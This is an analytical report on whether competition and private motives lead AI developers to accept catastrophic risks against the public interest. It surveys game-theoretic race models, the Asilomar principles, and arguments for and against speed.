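# Private ambition in the race to build strong AI, and whether it could override the common good

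## The worry, its parts and the terms it uses

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The people who run them stand to gain great wealth, influence over how everyone else lives, and a place in history if they get there first. The technology could also do enormous harm if its makers misuse it or lose control of it, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. The worry is that these rewards, and the fear of losing them to a rival, will lead those few people to take risks that the public would refuse if asked.

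Some insiders share this worry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Within days, the heads of both companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, argued for slowing the work so that safety research could catch up (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*), but both companies kept competing. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects on democratic grounds that the companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

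### Terms

Strong AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, but the worry does not depend on AI having one. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI system can follow a harmful strategy whether or not it has experiences. They define AGI a little more strictly, as AI at the level of the most competent humans, and keep the word "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that. A few writers think strong AI already exists, but others disagree. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the group's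 standard for an employee.

A race is a contest in which being first is worth more than being second, so speed itself has value. Two bakeries on one street compete without racing, because the slower one still sells bread. In this report, a developer is a company or project trying to build strong AI, together with the people who make its decisions. Two developers race if they expect the loser to get very little or to live under whatever the winner decides. This expectation is enough to start a race even if it is wrong. For example, some writers believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and a developer who believes this will hurry.

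A private motive is a reason to build that comes from what the developer would gain: money, power, fame, the satisfaction of curiosity, a longer life, or beating a rival. It need not be shameful. Someone who wants cancer cured has a public motive, and if they also want to be the person who cures it, they have a private one too. Most people who do anything difficult have some of each.

The common good covers the interests of everyone affected, including a say in the risks that others impose on them. Private motives can conflict with it because of externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people who did not make it. Factory smoke is the textbook example of such a cost. Strong AI could have very large externalities of both kinds, since a new medicine would help people who never paid the developer and a loss of control could kill people with no connection to the company.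 Like nuclear fission, strong AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, often military ones. The danger therefore includes deliberate harm as well as accidents, and governments have their own reasons to want strong AI built.

### The developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead the race: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Their scores are close on an index that combines nine tests. Anthropic's best public model scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's best model is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The order changes quickly. An Anthropic model was first on 27 October, when Artificial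 Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index, Google overtook it a day later with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic was first again by 18 November. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Meta and SpaceX, the maker of Grok, have much less of the market. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are further behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months. Hardware is part of the reason, since 72% of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) expects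 the leading group to shrink to Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market and OpenAI cannot yet. That forecast is based on access to capital, and OpenAI's models are still among the leaders in quality.

### Four claims

The worry bundles together four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

1. A few people decide. A small number of founders, executives and directors choose whether to train a more powerful system, how long to test it and when to release it.
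2. Their private motives differ from the common good. The path that serves them best is faster or riskier than the path that serves everyone best.
3. Rivalry makes them act on the difference. Left alone, they might take their time; with a competitor weeks behind, they don't.
4. Nothing outside them stops it. Courts, regulators, shareholders, employees and customers lack either the power or the will to hold them back.

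There is a theoretical reason to expect a developer's interests to differ from humanity's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk, even if they value their own survival. But this difference does little damage if regulators enforce strict limits, and rivalry can do damage even when developers' interests hardly differ from humanity's. Two developers who care only about humanity may race as hard as two greedy ones if each is convinced that it would develop AI more safely than the other. In that case personal ambition is not the cause, and replacing the people in charge would not stop the race.

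Developers can also exaggerate a rivalry. American advocates of speed often name China as the competitor that rules out slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying behind the story comes from the technology industry. If they are right, developers helped create some of the pressure they say they are under, and the claim about rivalry partly reduces to the claim about motives.

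### Two ways to disregard other people

"Overriding the common good" can mean that a developer imposes on others a risk that outweighs the benefit to them, or that it decides for others without their consent, even if the result is good. People arguing about AI companies often switch from one meaning to the other.

A developer might sincerely expect a 95% chance of abundance and a 5% chance of catastrophe, and press ahead. Whether this harms people on balance depends on how good the abundance is, how bad the catastrophe is, and whether the 5% is right. Better forecasts would help answer that question, but they can't settle the complaint about consent, which is about who weighed the benefits against the risks. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well.

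A developer could also have consent and still expose people to a bad bet. Voters might approve a reckless programme, and the people at risk would include children and foreigners who had no vote.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the complaint about consent personal. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, writing at 58, says that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström lives to 65. Even for readers who estimate the danger differently, the relationship is odd, because a stranger's business decisions bear on someone's survival and that person has no vote, no contract and no practical way to opt out.

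### Where the worry comes from

Writers on AI risk described the race problem well before there was much competition to build strong AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed how a decisive lead could benefit whoever held it. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model in which competing teams trade safety for speed. The basic mechanism has not changed since. Rendall and colleagues write that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever drops the most precautions. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

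The worry reached a wider public through the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference in California that have since gathered more than 5,700 signatures. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This is narrower than a promise not to race, though people often cite the principles as one. A developer can try to be first and still comply, so long as it works with the others to keep safety standards up. Principle 18 rejects an arms race outright, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

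Principle 23, "Common Good", is the most relevant to this question. It allows superintelligence only if the work serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. That rules out building it for private gain, but does not clearly require anyone to ask humanity first. A developer who felt sure they knew what benefits everyone could sign it in good faith. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a related problem. Hibbard argued that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities fairly, and that such trust has been misplaced many times in history.

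Later campaigns put more emphasis on public consent. A 2025 statement from the same institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It has more than 106,000 signatures.

### The case for ambition and speed

The opposite view is much older. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. In a better-known passage, an invisible hand leads a merchant who "intends only his own gain" to serve an end he never had in mind. By pursuing his own interest, he "frequently promotes that of the society" more effectively than when he means to (extract at The Victorian Web).

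This describes a good deal of what AI companies do. Users get better models at lower prices because rivals are close behind, whether or not the companies care about humanity. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the model it replaced while raising its score by five points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

But Smith's word was "frequently", and the economist Jonathan Wight points out that Smith used the image of the invisible hand three times for three different things: superstition in early societies, the way the spending of the rich reaches the poor, and merchants' preference for investing at home. None of these is a general law that self-interest serves the public. The merchant in the famous passage also risks mainly his own capital. When losses fall on outsiders, economists since Smith have expected markets to produce too much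 risky activity. The invisible hand is therefore a weak argument about catastrophe, even though it is a strong one about the price and quality of AI models.

A newer argument for speed weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives of people now dying of disease and old age, many of whom strong AI might save. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. If success would multiply a person's remaining years by N, a launch raises that person's expected years as long as the chance that it kills them is below 1 − 1/N. If N is 35, the threshold is about 97%, which is close to the result of Bostrom's simplest model. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable. Further models add the progress of safety research, a preference for sooner over later,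 and the declining value of each extra year, and in these too a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The result depends on Bostrom's choice to take a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who already exist and gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom says at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would have to be included before anyone could name the best timeline all things considered. Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison also raises the question of consent again, because surgeons ask their patients for permission to operate.

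Others defend speed on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead over China because a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to stop and fix problems. This works only if the leader actually does so, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present American government would.

Some critics reject the terms of the whole debate. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that talk of godlike AI, including the warnings, serves the people building it by casting them as humanity's reluctant guardians and drawing attention away from present harms, such as surveillance at work. On this view, private ambition is already overriding the common good, and talk of a future catastrophe helps to hide it.

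### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a motive, and founders with different motives can behave in the same way. One who moves fast may want money, may fear a worse rival, or may think, as Bostrom does, that every month of delay means more deaths. Founders' own statements help, but founders need investors, recruits and friendly regulators, so they have strong reason to give a flattering account of themselves. Private messages that courts have forced into the open are better evidence, though lawyers chose which ones to put before the judge.

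The feared catastrophe has not happened, so researchers cannot use past cases to estimate how often racing causes one and have to rely on indirect evidence. A formal model can show that a race makes developers cut safety under certain assumptions, but it cannot show that those assumptions describe Anthropic or Google. People in experiments really do compete, but only for a few dollars. The builders of the atomic bomb faced comparably large stakes, but they worked for governments, mostly in wartime, on something everyone involved knew was a weapon. The most direct evidence about rivalry is what the AI companies have done under pressure since 2025, but it covers a short period without a catastrophe. Outside checks are the easiest part of the worry to examine, because charters and statutes are public and show who holds the votes. It is harder to know whether a board or a regulator would use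 its powers against a company in the lead until one of them tries.

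## Formal models of a race between developers

In a simple model, two developers of strong AI can each take care or hurry. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 3. If both hurry, the danger rises and neither gains on the other, so each gets 1. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. Each developer therefore does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival takes care, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. So both hurry and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care.

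Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if neither talked than if both did. The outcome in which both developers hurry is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for overtaking a careful rival. If a catastrophe would be bad enough to reduce that payoff to 2, a developer that expects its rival to take care will do the same, while one that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry. This game, called a trust dilemma, has two equilibria, and the developers' beliefs about each other determine which one they reach. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe an ongoing disagreement over which game fits AI. Critics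 of a moratorium reason as if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, while several recent modellers think it is a trust dilemma.

### How much safety a race destroys

The prisoner's dilemma gives each developer only two choices, so it cannot show how large the risk becomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates that risk for any number of developers. It appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, and most later work starts from its model.

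There are n developers, all trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 1, the least skilled developer taking no precautions ties with the most skilled developer taking all of them, since both score 0. If μ is 10, skipping precautions gives a developer very little advantage.

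A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the developer considers a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth when they wrote, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One of them could then reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε.

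- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The winner's AI works with probability s, and the difference between its own success and a rival's is e, so the extra chance is worth ε × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Developers keep cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

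s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, everyone chooses total safety and the risk is zero. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety chosen (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The developers themselves are worse off as a result. If two developers with e = 1 both chose total safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects 0.25. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, except that each developer chooses a level of safety from a continuous range rather than from two options.

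Unexpectedly, information about capabilities increases the risk. For two developers with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the risk is 25% if nobody knows any capability. If each knows only its own, the risk rises to 50%, because a developer that knows it is weak gambles on low safety. Each developer sets its safety at half its capability, so the risk is high whenever both have low capability. If both capabilities are public, the risk is about 52%, because the leader knows how much safety it can maintain and still win, which is very little when its lead is small.

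### Where ambition enters

Private ambition enters the model through e. Founders who want the fortune or fame of being first get little of what they want if a rival succeeds, so their e is large. Someone who wants cancer cured and doesn't care who cures it has an e near zero. But e can be just as large for an idealist who distrusts the rival, so in this model, too, selfless developers may race as hard as greedy ones.

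If e is zero, beating a rival is worth nothing, so no developer has a reason to cut safety and there is no risk. When no developer knows any capability, including its own, there is also no risk once e falls to μ/n. But when each developer knows only its own capability, a small e can still leave substantial risk. With two developers and μ = 1, the formula for that case gives a risk of about a third as e approaches zero. The developers' scores are then so close that a tiny cut in safety is enough to overtake a rival, so even a slight preference for winning keeps the race going.

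The model includes only the developers, so it has no public to suffer the disaster or be consulted about it. It also leaves out time, since each developer chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what a rival does. Finally, the winner loses only some of its lead by being completely safe. Real precautions cost money and take months even without competitors, so a developer with no rivals might still skimp on them.

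### Races that take time

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer either spends resources on following safety rules or ignores them and moves k times as fast. Developers who always ignore the rules lose everything with probability p. Developers copy whoever is doing better rather than calculating their best strategy, and the model shows which behaviour spreads.

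When the prize is close and large, developers who all skip safety finish k times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. The group does better by developing safely if p is above 1 − 1/k. But when developers copy one another, safe development spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3k), because a careful developer who meets a careless one loses the whole prize. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe development takes over even though all the developers would be better off if everyone developed safely.

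Below 33%, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and Han and his colleagues warn that regulation in that range would reduce welfare. But "welfare" in the model means the developers' own average payoff. The main version also assumes that a setback harms only the developer who took the risk, although they report the same zones when the developers share the setback.

Who competes with whom also affects how common unsafe development is. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same game on networks. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers competed with very many others and most competed with only a few. It hardly changed on a grid where every developer had the same number of competitors. The three leading AI companies all compete directly with one another, which looks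 more like the grid.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking developers that calculate their moves and can watch each other. Each keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. More capability raises a developer's own profits and lowers its rival's, but every advance of the leading system carries some chance of a disaster that ends both developers' profits. In the basic version, the danger comes only from advancing, so it ends once both have stopped.

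If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. If a developer's rival stops level with it, going a little further would raise the developer's profits by some percentage but risk losing all of them. Past a certain point the risk outweighs the gain, so the developer stops too. The rival can foresee this, so it can stop first without falling behind. In every equilibrium, the technology gets no further than that point, and at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

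Competition for market share makes developers stop later. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of progress raises profits by 30% even without any change in market share, and the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of progress and grows. If the developers split the market evenly whatever they do, the paper's formulas put the stopping point at about 1.0 units, where the rate of disaster is 0.3. If each unit of lead multiplies a developer's odds in the market by about 2.7, the stopping point moves to about 3.5 units, where the rate is 0.8. In this example, rivalry makes the technology far more dangerous before any developer stops, but it does not prevent stopping altogether.

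That reassuring result can fail if news of a stop arrives too slowly, because there is then an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If each has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational developers are unlikely to race forever.

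In the worked example, when news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas put the thresholds at roughly a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. Both thresholds are low, but the example also assumes that the rate of disaster is twice the rate at which a developer's own progress increases its profit. Faster news does not always help, because it protects a developer who stops first but also leaves a developer with less to lose by continuing until the other side has stopped. At a moderate level of trust, somewhat better monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop together, and only much better monitoring restores restraint.

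*Racing to Ruin* ends with a more worrying variation, in which systems stay dangerous after their developers stop improving them, so stopping no longer brings safety. Developers who already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so a higher level of background danger can prolong the race.

### What the pressure to race is made of

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the separate parts of the pressure that developers feel, which none of the work above does. In the model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any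 one developer wipes out all three.

Gan measures the pressure by asking how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody, the answer is 0.25% a month. A racing developer demands about 8.3%, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, since money that comes later is worth slightly less. This part is there even under the common rule.
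- An externality accounts for 0.50 points. Each of the three developers bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- The contest accounts for 7.5 points. Arriving a month earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize.

The contest is pure rivalry, because some developer wins the prize no matter how slowly they all go. The speed each developer adds to win it is therefore wasted from the group's point of view.

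Racing developers take 18 months to get through the period and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. Without the contest, but with everything else the same, they would take 55 months and the probability would be 12%.

These figures rest on assumptions and don't measure ambition. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make that choice rational. The 7.5 points are the remainder. If companies hurry for another reason, such as believing that they are the safest developers, its effect is included in the contest's share.

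The split also depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. The contest explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second. With a starting catastrophe risk of 25%, the contest's share averages 44% across the two orders, so rivalry for the prize is no longer the larger part. Under all these changes, racing developers still go much faster than they would choose to go together.

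Restraint by a single company achieves little in Gan's model. If one of the three slows to the common pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Safety spending also has a limited effect. When every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing harder, and the risk is still 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

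The common rule maximises only the three developers' joint payoff, as something like a well-run cartel would, so it is not the common good. It leaves out the customers who would gain from faster progress and the outsiders who would die in a catastrophe. If three selfish companies acting together would go that much slower, their present speed is hard to defend as good business for the industry, let alone as good for everyone else.

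### Why a leader might hide a danger

Rivalry can also affect what developers tell the public. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a developer that finds proof that its model has a dangerous ability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves. But dangerous abilities tend to appear in advanced models, so a rival may also take the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead.

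In Ding's worked example, 70% of the developers who find such a danger have reached an advanced stage. The rival thinks it worth speeding up if the chance that the developer is advanced is at least 60%. Advanced developers have more to lose from pursuit, so fewer of them publish a warning (18%, compared with 28% of the others). The rival takes this difference into account and speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

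In Ding's model, a larger reward for warnings leads developers to issue more of them, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. If the reward is big enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the overall risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could warn. When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the channel.

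The result is more hopeful for developers who get no outside reward. They warn only if they expect the protection to outweigh the harm from a faster rival, so on average their warnings make everyone safer. But a company with a valuable lead has a private reason to withhold warnings about the dangers that outsiders most need to know about. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't measure how often real companies do this.

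### A catastrophe that cancels out

The gloomiest of the recent models first appeared in December 2025. It is also the simplest, and its weak point is easy to find. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy AGI now. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the winner takes a prize V, and otherwise a disaster costs each side D. The one that deploys can expect

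πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the one that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The disaster, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying beats waiting whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster is.

Suppose the system is as likely to be safe as not, the prize is 50, the loss from a disaster is 100 and the cost of deployment is 1. Deploying has an expected payoff of 25 − 50 − 1, or −26, while waiting has an expected payoff of −50. A rational developer therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of cases like this the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the disaster gets larger.

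The problem gets worse when developers believe their own systems are safer than their rivals'. Suppose the developer in this example believes that its rival's system would be safe only 40% of the time. Its expected loss from waiting is now 60, so its reason to deploy has grown by 10. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". It equals the difference in safety multiplied by D, so the developers who most fear disaster and most trust themselves have the strongest reason to hurry. Several AI companies have justified their work in almost these terms.

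Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys at once and with the same danger. If the rival would wait as well, waiting has a payoff of 0 in the example, which is better than −26. Tan acknowledges this and says that the model describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The claim that the size of the catastrophe cannot deter anyone therefore depends on the assumption that stopping would not change what the rival does.

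Tan offers two remedies. The first is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an uncertified system. Such a penalty does not cancel out, but it would have to equal 2D to remove the problem completely, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if D is the ruin of the world. The second is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, which is a promise to hand over part of very large profits. In the example above, the loser would have to receive just under half.

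### When developers hold back

Selfish developers can also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can speed up, slow down, pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than a developer at full speed. There is no danger while the leading system stays within what safety knowledge can handle, and the danger grows the further the system goes beyond that limit. The developers care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end those profits.

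The outcome depends on how high the risk is:

- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If the developers also discount the future in a certain way, endless racing is the only possible outcome.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Perpetual racing cannot happen in any equilibrium, even one in which developers make their conduct depend on everything that has gone before.

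Pacing here means advancing together at the speed of safety research. If one developer falls behind, it hurries to catch up while the leader considers whether to wait. A leader that breaks away earns extra profit only until the other developer catches up, and it puts its future profits at risk.

Suppose, as an invented example, that racing at full speed would raise both developers' profits by 10% a year and that safety knowledge advances at 60% of full speed. By the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing together is then more profitable than racing together if racing carries an effective disaster rate above 4% a year. This shared advantage is not enough to make pacing stable, because each developer can still be tempted to break away. Patience and faster safety research both help, but even when safety research moves almost as fast as the developers can, racing remains an equilibrium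 if the risk is low enough.

Two quite different models have the same pattern of equilibria across three bands of disaster risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents one of them, a simplified race game with payoffs designed for the laboratory. Against a rival who is always careful, a player can expect a payoff of 59 by always being careful too, or 121.6 by always cutting corners, provided no disaster strikes. If players must choose one habit for the whole game, cutting corners is the only equilibrium when it carries a disaster risk below 51.5%. Both habits are equilibria between 51.5% and 92.1%, and only care is an equilibrium above 92.1%.

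These thresholds are alarming because no player in this game would slow down for a 5 to 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, which is the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers, according to figures that Gan cites. But players lose only their winnings in a disaster. People who also considered their own deaths, or their children's, would hold back at a lower level of risk.

Roussel and colleagues allow for this in a model of two rival states. They fix the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning. If the players think it bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it mild, both race. In between, both would like a joint pause but need to trust each other. In some cases the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard takes the opportunity to keep racing. Racing is hardest to stop when the two are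 level, which is roughly where the leading AI companies are now. The players act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, so a founder who sincerely thinks the danger small will race even if it is large.

The models give different results on openness because their assumptions about timing differ. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals raises the risk. In their older model, developers choose their level of safety once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In their newer model, developers can respond to each other, and one that keeps its best system secret can build a lead before anyone reacts. AI companies make repeated choices and have stronger models than the ones they release, so the newer result seems the better guide to them.

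All these models therefore depend on a few assumptions that modelling cannot test. Racing is dangerous if a developer that loses would get almost nothing it wanted, if a rival would not notice a pause or would not follow it, and if the people in charge think the risk is low. Under different assumptions, the same selfish developers slow down.

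## Models of a developer's own stakes and optimism

A developer with no rival may still take a risk that everyone else would refuse, because it stands to gain more than they do, or to lose less. Suppose a project ends in disaster with probability p and otherwise succeeds. Compared with not going ahead, success is worth G to the person deciding, and disaster costs them L. Going ahead has an expected value of

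(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive whenever

p < G/(G + L).

If the developer's gain from success (G) equals their loss from disaster (L), they accept any risk up to 50%. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad for society as success would be good, society should accept at most 1%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show a wide range of risks that the developer would take and society would not. At a risk of 10%, with G set at 1 for both, the developer expects to gain 0.8 and society expects to lose 9.

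Many experts put the danger inside that range. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). But these estimates cover anything that any developer might do, while p is the risk that one decision adds, which could be much smaller.

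The gap comes partly from unequal shares of the gains. A founder gets a fortune if the project succeeds and most people get better services, but each of them has one life to lose. The gap also depends on who is counted, because including future generations makes L far larger. The size of the population does not create the gap. If eight billion people each stood to gain and lose exactly what the developer does, G and L would both be eight billion times as large and the limit would still be 50%.

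### How each motive changes the limit

Money raises G, but not in proportion to the sums involved. A founder with $10 billion who makes another $90 billion can buy little that was out of reach before. Money probably does more harm by keeping L low, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a release would add $100 billion to the value of a company already worth $100 billion, while a disaster would bankrupt the company and do $1 trillion of damage to outsiders. The owners stand to gain $100 billion or lose $100 billion, so they accept a risk of disaster of up to 50%. If they had to pay for all the damage, their limit would be about 8%.

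Power is different because one person gains power over others at their expense. The desire for it therefore raises the developer's limit on acceptable risk and lowers society's. If success would put a few people permanently in charge, society might be worse off even if the technology works perfectly, in which case society has no reason to accept any risk.

Fame goes mostly to whoever is first, so it gives developers a reason to hurry even when the public would get the same invention from someone else a year later. Fear of disgrace gives them a reason to be careful about ordinary disasters, but a disaster that kills everyone would leave nobody to blame them.

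Researchers driven by scientific curiosity enjoy much of their reward while they work, before anyone knows how the project will end. If the work is worth B to them whatever happens, the limit on the risk they will accept becomes (G + B)/(G + L). With G and L both at 1 and B at 0.5, the limit rises from 50% to 75%, and once B is as large as L, they will accept any risk. Salaries and shares that employees sell before a launch have the same effect.

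### The wish to live long enough

Strong AI might cure ageing, and people who hope to benefit must be alive when it arrives. The rule above gives the 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model when L is the 40 years that people now alive have left on average, and G is the 1,360 years they would gain if superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%.

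The 97% limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% also depends on people valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. If they instead valued a lifespan by, say, its square root, 1,400 years would be worth about six times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the limit would be 83%.

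Bostrom's calculation covers everyone now alive, not only developers. Old and ill people have an especially strong interest in speed, so a founder who hurries to live longer may be serving them too. Conflicts over timing arise because waiting can make a launch safer, but some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough.

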